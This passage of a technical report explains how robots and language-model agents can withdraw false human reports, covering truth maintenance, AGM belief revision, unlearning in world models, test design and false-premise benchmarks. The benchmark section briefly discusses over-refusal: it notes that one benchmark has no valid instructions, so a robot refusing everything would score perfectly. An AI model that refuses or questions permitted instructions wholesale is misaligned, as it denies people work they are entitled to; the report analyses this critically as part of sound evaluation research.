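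A robot that stored only "0.8" cannot tell these cases apart. It needs a record of each report and of how each person knew.

Dividing by the likelihood ratio works only if the belief hasn't faded since the report. Suppose the technician spoke two hours after the receptionist. At the hourly rates used earlier for ageing reports, the probability had faded from 0.5 after her report to 0.37 by then, and his report raised it to 0.70. If the robot divides the odds by 4 to withdraw her report, the probability falls to 0.37 and the robot takes the short corridor. But his report alone would have raised the usual 0.2 to 0.5, so the long corridor is the better choice. The division removed her report at full strength, although two hours had already weakened it. The safer method is to restore the belief the robot held just before she spoke and replay the log without her report.

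The last step can affect people who had nothing to do with the mistake. Suppose a cleaner with a record of 8 true and 2 false reports had said that the corridor was open. The robot, 80% sure of a blockage, counted his report as an error and lowered its estimate of his accuracy to 8/11, or 73%. When it withdraws the two "blocked" reports, it should cancel that error too. If it then sees that the corridor was open all along, its estimate of his accuracy rises to 9/11, or 82%. The receptionist's estimated accuracy does not fall if she was right about the other corridor. A builder can avoid much of this work by having the robot check people's reports only against what it has observed itself.

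The robot should mark a false report as withdrawn but keep it in the log, because it still needs the report to judge the speaker. Old records are also worth keeping because they may still be the right answer to a question about the past, as *PACMI* (2026) notes in describing a memory system for language-model agents.

### Tracking reasons: truth maintenance

Programs that carry out the first four steps date from the 1970s. A *truth maintenance system* runs alongside a reasoning program and records which conclusions came from which premises. Jon Doyle built an influential one in 1979. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) explains that the system labels a belief "in" if at least one noncircular chain of valid reasons supports it, and "out" otherwise.

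Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes how a truth maintenance system deletes an assumption. The system labels the assumption "out" and follows the links forward to the conclusions that depend on it, labeling each of those "out" too unless it has another justification. Suppose the robot concluded from the receptionist's report that the short corridor was blocked, and from this that large parcels had to go by the freight lift. If a notice about the corridor's width also supports the conclusion about parcels, withdrawing her report removes the belief that the corridor is blocked but keeps the conclusion about parcels.

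de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, attached to each conclusion the sets of assumptions it rests on. "The short corridor is blocked" might have two such sets: "the receptionist saw it" and "the technician saw it". If he had only repeated her, the second set would instead be "the receptionist saw it and the technician repeated her correctly". Dropping the assumption that she saw it would then remove all support for the conclusion, as in the last row of the table. The system also stores combinations of assumptions known to be contradictory, so that it doesn't try them again. Conflicting reports can stay in the same database, because each conclusion carries its own conditions. The drawback is that the number of possible sets doubles with every assumption, and 20 assumptions already allow more than a million.

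Peter Gärdenfors's main objection was that keeping track of where every belief came from takes far more work than it is worth, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never compared the amounts of work involved. When reasons are simple, with no "unless" clauses, the time for an update grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. The objection is also weaker for a robot that learns from people, because it will routinely have to withdraw justifications if one report in five is false.

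A more practical difficulty is deciding what to withdraw. Shapiro notes that these systems can find all the assumptions behind a contradiction, but how to choose the one at fault is much less clear. One system listed the assumptions and asked its user to choose. The labels "in" and "out" also cannot represent a probability of 0.5. The delivery robot can use the links to find the affected beliefs, then use Bayes' rule to recompute them and work out which source was probably wrong.

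#### Finding the links

Correcting a model this way depends on having the right links between statements. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found that a program given the true links in a conversation identified every statement affected by a correction, including indirectly affected ones that a search of only the immediate links missed. PACMI's test data also came with the links already marked, but a language-model agent usually has to work them out from text.

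*TRACE* (2026) has a language model propose many possible links and then check each one against the original observations. A later conversation about train travel, for example, doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination may invalidate a recommendation made for the old one. Both stages rely on the model's judgment, so the system can miss a link. Logging everything an agent read before it wrote a note doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *MemShift* (2026) points out, the log only approximates what the note depends on. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that errors in the links can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

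The delivery robot can correct its beliefs more easily if ordinary code updates them, since the code can record the link when it uses a report. If the robot can't finish a correction at once, it should keep a list of what remains. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends including failed checks from earlier revisions in the next one. The links are also useful when nobody made a mistake. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) deals with records that were accurate until something else changed, as when a ladder is gone but the robot still plans to avoid it.

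### Changing as little as possible: the AGM account

Logicians developed another answer that doesn't require a record of sources. It is called *AGM* after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. The set can change in three ways:

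- *Expansion* adds a sentence and removes nothing.
- *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with as little else as possible.
- *Revision* adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent, by first contracting to remove the sentence's negation and then expanding.

The agent can often choose which belief to give up. Suppose the robot believes that the receptionist looked at the corridor today, that anyone who looks gets it right, and therefore that the corridor is blocked. When it finds the corridor open, it has to drop one of the first two beliefs. AGM uses a ranking called *epistemic entrenchment*, which places beliefs higher if they are more useful for explaining and deciding, and the agent gives up lower-ranked beliefs first. The theory requires this ranking, but the builder has to supply it and keep it up to date. Doyle argues that a ranking detailed enough to replace recorded reasons would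 take at least as much work to maintain as the reasons themselves.

The most disputed part of the theory is a principle called *recovery*, under which an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back should regain everything it lost. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you stop believing that she had a child. Later a reliable source tells you that she did. By the recovery principle, you would now believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although only the novel supported this. This happens because contraction removes as little as possible. It leaves behind the sentence "if she had a child, she had a son", which is harmless until you learn that she had a child.

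A *belief base* avoids this. It contains only beliefs held in their own right, and the agent derives the rest from them when needed. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob infers the second from the first because he believes that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. Their beliefs were the same at first but had different grounds, as with the two ways of arriving at 0.8.

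Standard AGM revision also requires the agent to accept every new sentence. A robot built this way would believe whoever spoke last, as the Autonomous City Explorer did in Munich. Later versions drop this requirement. In *semi-revision*, for example, the agent accepts a statement that contradicts its beliefs only if it values the statement more than those beliefs. A robot using Bayes' rule makes a similar comparison with probabilities, so it can also accept a statement in part. The robot should borrow the belief base from the AGM literature, storing reports and observations and deriving everything else from them.

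### When the true hypothesis has dropped out

Replaying the log does not help if the program can no longer represent the truth. A particle filter holds a limited number of guesses. Suppose a false report has lowered the probability of the true layout of a building to 0.05, and the filter then draws 20 independent guesses. The probability that none of them is right is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Once this has happened, the true layout has a share of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero. If a robot had kept the exact figure of 0.05, two independent readings in favour of the true layout from its 90% accurate sensor would raise the probability to 0.81. For the robot with 20 wrong guesses, the probability would stay at zero even after a thousand such readings, and withdrawing the false report would not change it.

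If the filter draws a new set of 20 guesses from the old one before any new evidence arrives, the chance that the true layout has disappeared rises from 36% to 52%. Using 100 guesses reduces the 36% risk to 0.6%, but a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 would still be missing 37% of the time.

A builder has several remedies:

- Store exact probabilities for a short list of important facts, such as which corridors are open, and use samples only for the rest.
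- Redraw in a way that guarantees a copy of every guess with at least an average share of the weight. With 20 guesses, this protects anything at 0.05 or above.
- Regularly add guesses from a broad prior, and weight them by the evidence that still stands.
- After withdrawing an important report, draw a completely new set from the original prior and replay the log without the report. This takes the most computing time, but it doesn't depend on what survived in the old set.

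An agent must not base new guesses on a withdrawn report. The video-game agent built by Colas and colleagues takes half of its proposed rules from a language model's reading of the advice the agent received. If someone withdrew that advice, the agent would have to generate those proposals again without it.

### Removing bad data from a neural world model

A neural world model has no separate entry for each report, so correcting it is harder. A false report can still get into its weights, for example if a builder trains it on video labelled with what people said about each corridor. There are three main ways to remove the effect:

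- **Retraining** starts again without the bad data. It is the most dependable method and usually the most expensive.
- **Targeted editing** changes selected weights directly. As Slocum and colleagues found with language models in 2025, this may change one statement without changing what follows from it.
- ***Machine unlearning*** tries to obtain the result of retraining at a lower cost. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) defines it as an operation that takes the trained model, a set of data to forget and a set to retain, and returns a new model.

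*ADE* (He and Zhang, 2026) combines editing and unlearning for Dreamer world models. Dreamer carries a memory from one step to the next, so a corrupted step also affects later steps. Deleting only that step from the data leaves traces of it in the later memory. *ADE* therefore treats every step from the corrupted one to the end of the episode as affected and recomputes the memory from the last clean point, much as the delivery robot replays its log.

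Their method also uses totals stored during the original training, which summarise the inputs to certain layers of the network. It runs the affected episodes through the network and subtracts their contribution from the totals. This leaves a summary of the good data, so the method doesn't need the good data itself. It then calculates, without further training, new weights that respond less to patterns found mainly in the bad data.

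In one test, He and Zhang added 2,000 short segments to a million clean steps from a simulated running robot. Each segment contained an unusual state, and in half of the segments a particular action in that state reversed the robot's velocity. The table shows how well different corrections worked. The planning score measures how well the model ranks possible plans, with 1 being perfect, and the last column gives the score of a controller trained inside the model.

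| Model | Still predicts the false reversal | Planning score | Controller's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data only | 0% | 0.67 | 34.0 |
| Corrupted, no correction | 100% | 0.45 | 34.5 |
| Further training on clean data | 0% | 0.37 | 24.4 |
| Training away from the bad data | 100% | 0.44 | 33.1 |
| An earlier editing method | 6% | 0.52 | 30.2 |
| ADE | 0% | 0.61 | 36.3 |

Further training removed the false prediction but damaged the model in other ways. ADE removed it 4.4 times faster and with little damage. Its lead over the clean model in the last column is probably due to chance, since each figure averages only three training runs. With two other simulated robots, further training brought the model's single-step predictions slightly closer to those of a clean model than ADE did.

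ADE needs the stored totals and a list of the corrupted steps. The researchers had that list because they had inserted the corruption themselves. A builder would have to compile it from the log by finding every piece of training data that a false report had influenced.

*Forgetting to Improve* (2026) also removes data from an agent's world model, but it chooses what to remove by how much the removal reduces the model's uncertainty in situations that matter for the agent's plans. A true report can increase uncertainty if it contradicts the others, so this test is not a reliable way to tell which reports are false.

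None of this is necessary for a report that exists only in the belief store, which the robot can withdraw with a short calculation.

### A simulated settlement

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested both record-keeping and trust in a simulated mining settlement. The study is a preprint from the company Taniwha AI and covers a single simulated world that the company built, so its numbers may not apply to other settings.

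In one set of experiments, saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, and the faces collapsed days later. A fixed procedure, called the tribunal, then decided the cause. It examined a face closely for tool marks only if the damage was unexpected. The experiments compared two versions of the program that differed only in whether a belief about a face's warning signs also recorded the reading it had replaced. Without that record, a warning that had appeared overnight looked like an old one, so the tribunal skipped the close examination.

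| 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent party blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The extra record let the tribunal reach the right verdict in cases it had previously got wrong. The improvement did not come from greater caution, because the number of unexplained cases stayed the same.

The tribunal could also use the inhabitants' beliefs, which helped or misled it depending on what they contained. When the researchers made all tool marks unreadable, the tribunal blamed innocent parties in 60 of 102 cases if it could use those beliefs, and left all 102 unexplained if it couldn't. None of the inhabitants had seen the sabotage. When the researchers gave some of them a true first-hand account, the tribunal correctly named 16 more saboteurs, and it never named the wrong person on the basis of such an account.

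In a separate experiment, all five inhabitants received the same false claim about a nonexistent load of ore. Inhabitants set in advance to trust the source made between 837 and 961 attempts per run to act on the claim over a simulated week, while those set to distrust it made none. A third group, which accepted the claim without any trust check, made between 884 and 992. The simulation rejected all 5,455 attempts by the two groups that accepted the claim, so the falsehood never entered the settlement's official record.

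The result doesn't show that distrust is the better policy, because the source never told the distrusting inhabitants anything true, so they missed nothing by rejecting everything it said. Most of the other groups' losses came from a gap in the program, which never used a failed attempt as evidence against the belief behind it.

A delivery robot can use Bayes' rule to revise its confidence in a report. Suppose it is 80% sure of a report that a parcel is waiting in a certain room, and it has a 10% chance of overlooking a parcel that is there. If it searches the room and finds no parcel, the probability that the report is true falls to 0.29. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.04, and the robot can stop looking.

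## Testing whether the agent handles unreliable information well

Counting successful deliveries is not enough to test a delivery robot, because it can complete every errand and still have false beliefs about its building. A tester has to know which reports were true, what state every corridor was in, and what the robot believed at the time. Ordinary use rarely shows which reports were true, so the tester should stage the reports.

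### The test plan

The tester opens and blocks corridors on a schedule and gives the speakers a script that determines which of their reports are false. The robot chooses its own routes, because avoiding places is one of the faults the tester is looking for. The tester also logs the state of the corridors the robot doesn't visit.

| Test | What the speakers do | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
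| Random errors | One speaker gives false reports at a fixed rate, from 0% to 90% in separate runs | Giving every speaker the same weight |
| Shared errors | Three speakers repeat one notice, which is sometimes wrong | Counting copies as independent evidence |
| Deliberate errors | A speaker tells the truth about 50 small matters, then lies about a ramp | Taking a big risk because of a good record on small matters |
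| Change midway | A speaker is right 90% of the time for 50 reports, then 50% of the time | Relying on an out-of-date record |

A false-report rate between 10% and 20% is plausible for honest speakers. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2002 study in which people misremembered an object's location in about one in seven trials.

Three comparison agents should make the same trips as the robot. One ignores all reports, one believes all of them, and one knows how accurate each speaker is and who copies whom. In the corridor example, with one speaker who makes random errors, these agents' average trip times in minutes would be as follows.

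| False reports | Ignores reports | Believes all | Knows the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 11.3 | 5.9 |

If the tester used only a 20% rate of false reports, a robot that believed everyone would look perfect, because it would take the same routes as the best-informed agent. At 40%, the same would be true of a robot that ignored everyone. The tester therefore needs a range of rates to tell both robots apart from the best-informed agent. At 90%, the best-informed agent gains by doing the opposite of what the speaker's reports suggest.

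Trip times vary a lot by chance, so all the agents should face the same mornings and hear the same reports. At the 40% rate, an agent that believes every report takes an average of 0.72 minutes longer per trip than one that ignores them all. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.25 minutes takes about 370 trips per agent if the agents share the same mornings, and about 990 if they don't. Few testers can run a physical robot that often, so most of the trips will have to be simulated, with the rest run in the building to confirm the results.

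### The measures

#### Brier score

The Brier score measures how close the robot's probabilities are to what happened. It is the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability the robot gave to a blockage, and x is 1 if the corridor was blocked and 0 if it was open. A perfect score is 0. The table shows the probabilities that three robots give on four mornings, using the receptionist who is 80% accurate.

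| Report and true state | Weighs reports correctly | Believes all | Ignores reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blocked", blocked | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "Blocked", open | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "Open", open | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "Open", open | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Over many mornings, the scores would settle at about 0.12, 0.20 and 0.16. The robot that believes everything has the worst score, although its trip times at this error rate are as good as possible. Its overconfidence would matter if the task changed. For example, if the long corridor took 13 minutes instead of 10, a "blocked" report from the receptionist would no longer justify the detour, but this robot would still take it.

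#### Calibration

To check calibration, the tester groups the mornings by the probability the robot stated, then compares each group's average stated probability with how often the corridor was blocked on those mornings. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

Suppose three colleagues repeat one notice that is right 80% of the time, and the robot treats them as independent. When all three say "blocked", which happens on 32% of mornings, it states a probability of 0.94, but the corridor is blocked on only half of those mornings. When all three say "open", it states 0.004, and the true figure is 0.059. The calibration error is

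0.32 × 0.44 + 0.68 × 0.055 = 0.18

If the three speakers really were independent, the same robot would have an error of zero. The tester should therefore run both versions, keeping each speaker's accuracy the same.

Good calibration is not enough. The corridor is blocked on 20% of mornings, so a robot that stated 0.2 every morning would also have a calibration error of zero, even though it had learned nothing from anyone. The Brier score reveals this failure because it also depends on how well the forecasts separate blocked mornings from clear ones.

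A robot with a belief store already records these probabilities, but the tester has to extract them from a planner that runs on a language model. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) does this by adding a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and reading the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no". It also corrects for any bias towards one answer that the question causes. The tester should ask the question in a copy of the history so that it doesn't influence what the robot does next.

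#### Extra cost

The extra time is the robot's total time minus that of the agent that knows each speaker's accuracy, over the same trips. Suppose 40% of a speaker's reports are false, and the robot believes them all for 20 trips before it learns to ignore them. At 0.72 extra minutes per trip, its extra time reaches about 14 minutes and then stops growing. A robot that never learned would keep losing 72 minutes every 100 trips. The tester should therefore plot the running total of extra time, which levels off only if the robot learns.

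#### Steps to recover

To measure recovery from one false report, the tester runs two copies of the robot through the same trips, and only one hears the report. The recovery time is the number of steps until the copies agree again.

The robot's route and its belief can recover at different times. At the hourly rates used earlier for ageing reports, the robot returns to the short corridor two hours after a false "blocked" report, but its probability that the corridor is blocked takes seven hours to come within 0.05 of the other copy's. In some runs the robot may never recover. The tester should report how many runs ended without recovery, because an average over only the runs that recovered would leave out the worst cases.

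Recovery from a change in a speaker's accuracy takes longer. Suppose the robot starts with 8 true and 2 false reports on file and sees every outcome. The speaker is right 90% of the time for 50 reports, then starts guessing. If the robot simply counts true and false reports, it needs about 52 more, on average, before its estimate of his accuracy drops below the 71% needed to justify the detour. If it multiplies its old counts by 0.9 with each new report, it needs about 7. Following a guessing speaker adds 1.4 minutes per trip compared with ignoring him, so the robot loses about 73 minutes with the simple count and about 10 with the fading one.

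### Rare, costly errors

Suppose two robots both average 7 minutes over 1,000 trips. The first never takes more than 20 minutes. The second averages 6.5 minutes on 999 trips, but on the remaining one it believes a lie about a ramp and loses 500 minutes. A test of 100 trips would miss that trip nine times out of ten, and the second robot would then look half a minute faster.

The tester should therefore stage the lie about the ramp many times and report those results separately. If the robot has no accident in 300 staged lies, its accident rate per lie is probably below 1%, since a robot with a 1% rate would get through all 300 only about 5% of the time.

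An average score can also hide a failure that happens every time. In *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), agents had to move through simulated rooms and answer questions about them. One agent answered 45.5% of the questions correctly but never reached its target in 200 episodes. It got stuck in 172 of them and travelled about a metre on average. Another agent was right on 42.2% of the 128 questions for which the program could read its answer, but on only 6.8% of all 800 questions.

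### Two early studies with people

Two studies from the University of Colorado Boulder show how to test a robot with human informants. Their planners are old, but their experimental designs are still useful.

In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018), a small wheeled robot chased another through a mock home. A person watched security cameras and could volunteer statements such as "I know the Robber is in the Study", or answer yes-or-no questions that the robot chose. The researchers compared four conditions: no human input, volunteered statements only, answers only, and both. They tested three starting rooms on a map the person knew and two on an unfamiliar one. The averages in the paper suggest that each combination ran once, for a total of 20 runs. The person made 79 statements on the first map and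 66 on the second.

The robot caught its target in every run. It tended to be faster with requested answers than with volunteered statements, and on the familiar map it was always faster with volunteered statements than with no input. Burks and colleagues conclude that requested information was more valuable. But each condition had only two or three runs on each map, and the robot always used a plan designed for receiving answers, which put the runs without answers at a disadvantage. A fairer test would use a separate plan designed for each condition.

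In one run, the person mistakenly gave a series of false reports after the target passed a camera, and the robot's belief about the target's location moved to the wrong place. A later correct report fixed the error, but the researchers did not vary the person's accuracy, so the study can't show how often the robot would recover.

*HARPS* tested a simulated drone that had ten minutes to intercept a moving target in an area of one square kilometre. The drone's planner used fixed values for its human partner's accuracy and availability. With a simulated partner who had 90% accuracy and 90% availability, the drone intercepted the target in 82% of 250 trials, compared with 63% without a partner.

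The researchers then varied the partner's true accuracy and the accuracy the planner assumed, testing five values of each from 30% to 95%, with 50 trials per combination. The drone did about as well with a partner who was right half the time as with no partner. It did slightly worse when the assumed accuracy was too high than when it was too low. The assumed accuracy alone had no clearly significant effect, but the experiment could have missed a real one. With so few trials, chance can easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between two combinations.

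In the second part, 36 people each helped the drone in three conditions, in random order, with a 15-minute limit per run. The last column is a new calculation that counts each failed run as 15 minutes.

| Human input | Targets caught | Average time when caught | Average time, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 77.8% | 303 s | 436 s |
| Volunteered only | 88.9% | 313 s | 378 s |
| Both | 97.2% | 305 s | 322 s |
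| None (40 runs) | 47.5% | 338 s | 633 s |

The times in the third column hardly differ because they leave out every failure. Once the failures count, having both kinds of input cuts the average time by about half. (The paper's table gives 45.5% for the runs without a person, which is not possible with 40 runs. Its text gives 47.5%, or 19 runs.)

Volunteered statements did better here than answers, the reverse of the 2018 result, although the difference was only four people out of 36. Answers may have done worse because people answered just 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing them. More accurate people tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only 11% of the variation. The study did not assign people to different levels of accuracy, so it doesn't show what happens when a real partner is less accurate than the planner assumes.

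### Benchmarks with false premises

Recent benchmarks mostly put the false information in an instruction. For example, "Fetch the plate from the kitchen" implies there is a plate in the kitchen, and the benchmark tests what the robot does when there is no plate.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, showed models photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. In 957 of them, the instruction assumed something false about the scene, such as a request to turn off a monitor that was already off. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, questioned or declined 39.0% of the 6,069, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, 16.5%. Giving GPT 5.4 more time to reason made it question or decline fewer instructions. A prompt with explicit rules and examples raised the robotics model's rate to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000. However, the benchmark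 has no valid instructions, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

Su and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing each impossible instruction with a possible one. An agent has to go to a room, look for an object, and either identify it or report that it isn't there. In buildings the agents had not trained on, the best version reached the right room and made the right decision in 41.4% of cases. No agent scored above 6.1% on a stricter measure that also requires a thorough and efficient search. Most agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In 55.7% of the cases where an agent wrongly reported that an object was missing, the cause was that it had never reached the room.

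*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight models that control a robot arm directly, using 2,826 tasks with contradictory, false or impossible instructions. The models completed the original task 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points less often than when the instruction was valid. The arms often kept moving towards the original object and then failed to grasp it, so the lower completion rate is not in itself evidence of caution. To detect this, the researchers also ran a valid version of every task and examined failures only where the model had succeeded at that version. Telling the models to check the instruction first did not consistently help. A tester should likewise record where the delivery robot drove, because failing to reach a nonexistent room doesn't show that it doubted the report.

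Warning a model about false premises can help show why it fails. When *Beyond Description* (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro that a question might contain one, the number of answers that scored zero fell from 517 to 151. The paper attributes those 151 failures to misreading the scene and the other 366 to accepting the false premise. The warning could make a model doubt true statements, so testers should also add it to valid questions.

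Other benchmarks cover related problems. *VagueBench* (2026) removes details from instructions, and *NavTrust* (2026) covers unreliable sensing as well as unreliable language. Chu and Huang's scenarios test whether a model chooses worthwhile checks, and Marsden and colleagues' simulated settlement tests whether a program blames the right party. But in the false-premise tests of Yeke, Su, Hou and their colleagues, the agent doesn't hear from the same speaker repeatedly and later see who was right, so the scores don't measure whether it learns whom to rely on. To measure that, a tester still has to add those repeated exchanges and their outcomes.

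### What simulated speakers leave out

Simulated speakers make large tests practical, but they are usually better informed and more helpful than people. For instance, the guide in *Ask to Evolve* (2026) is a model that receives the target and a reference route. *DialNav* (2025) points out that an all-knowing guide can respond perfectly even to a vague "help", so the agent never has to ask a good question.

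In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated customers by having 451 people and 31 simulated customers bring the same 165 customer service tasks to the same software agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People wrote short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and gave fewer details at the start. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the people made it resemble them less overall. The gap may be different for robots, but Liang and colleagues' robot also received short, incomplete answers.

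In *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026), an agent searching for an object had similar success rates whether people or a model answered its questions. But people took 4 to 15 seconds to reply, while the model took as little as 2. A test that ignores waiting time would therefore favour agents that ask too many questions. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) recommends reporting the burden of an agent's questions together with its memory and failures.

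Simulated mistakes can also be too simple. In *HARPS*, when the correct answer was "east", a simulated partner who made a mistake was as likely to say "west" as "northeast", whereas a real person would more often be slightly off. One participant in the live study knowingly gave a false location to steer the drone away from a town it kept searching. Another placed the target in the wrong area, but this drew the drone in roughly the right direction and led to a capture. A script that only labels reports true or false would not distinguish these false reports from harmful ones.

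Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents on many tasks, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order. For the delivery robot, the tester could show some participants an outdated floor plan and others a current one, then let the robot question both groups. The participants can answer honestly, and the tester still knows which reports are false.
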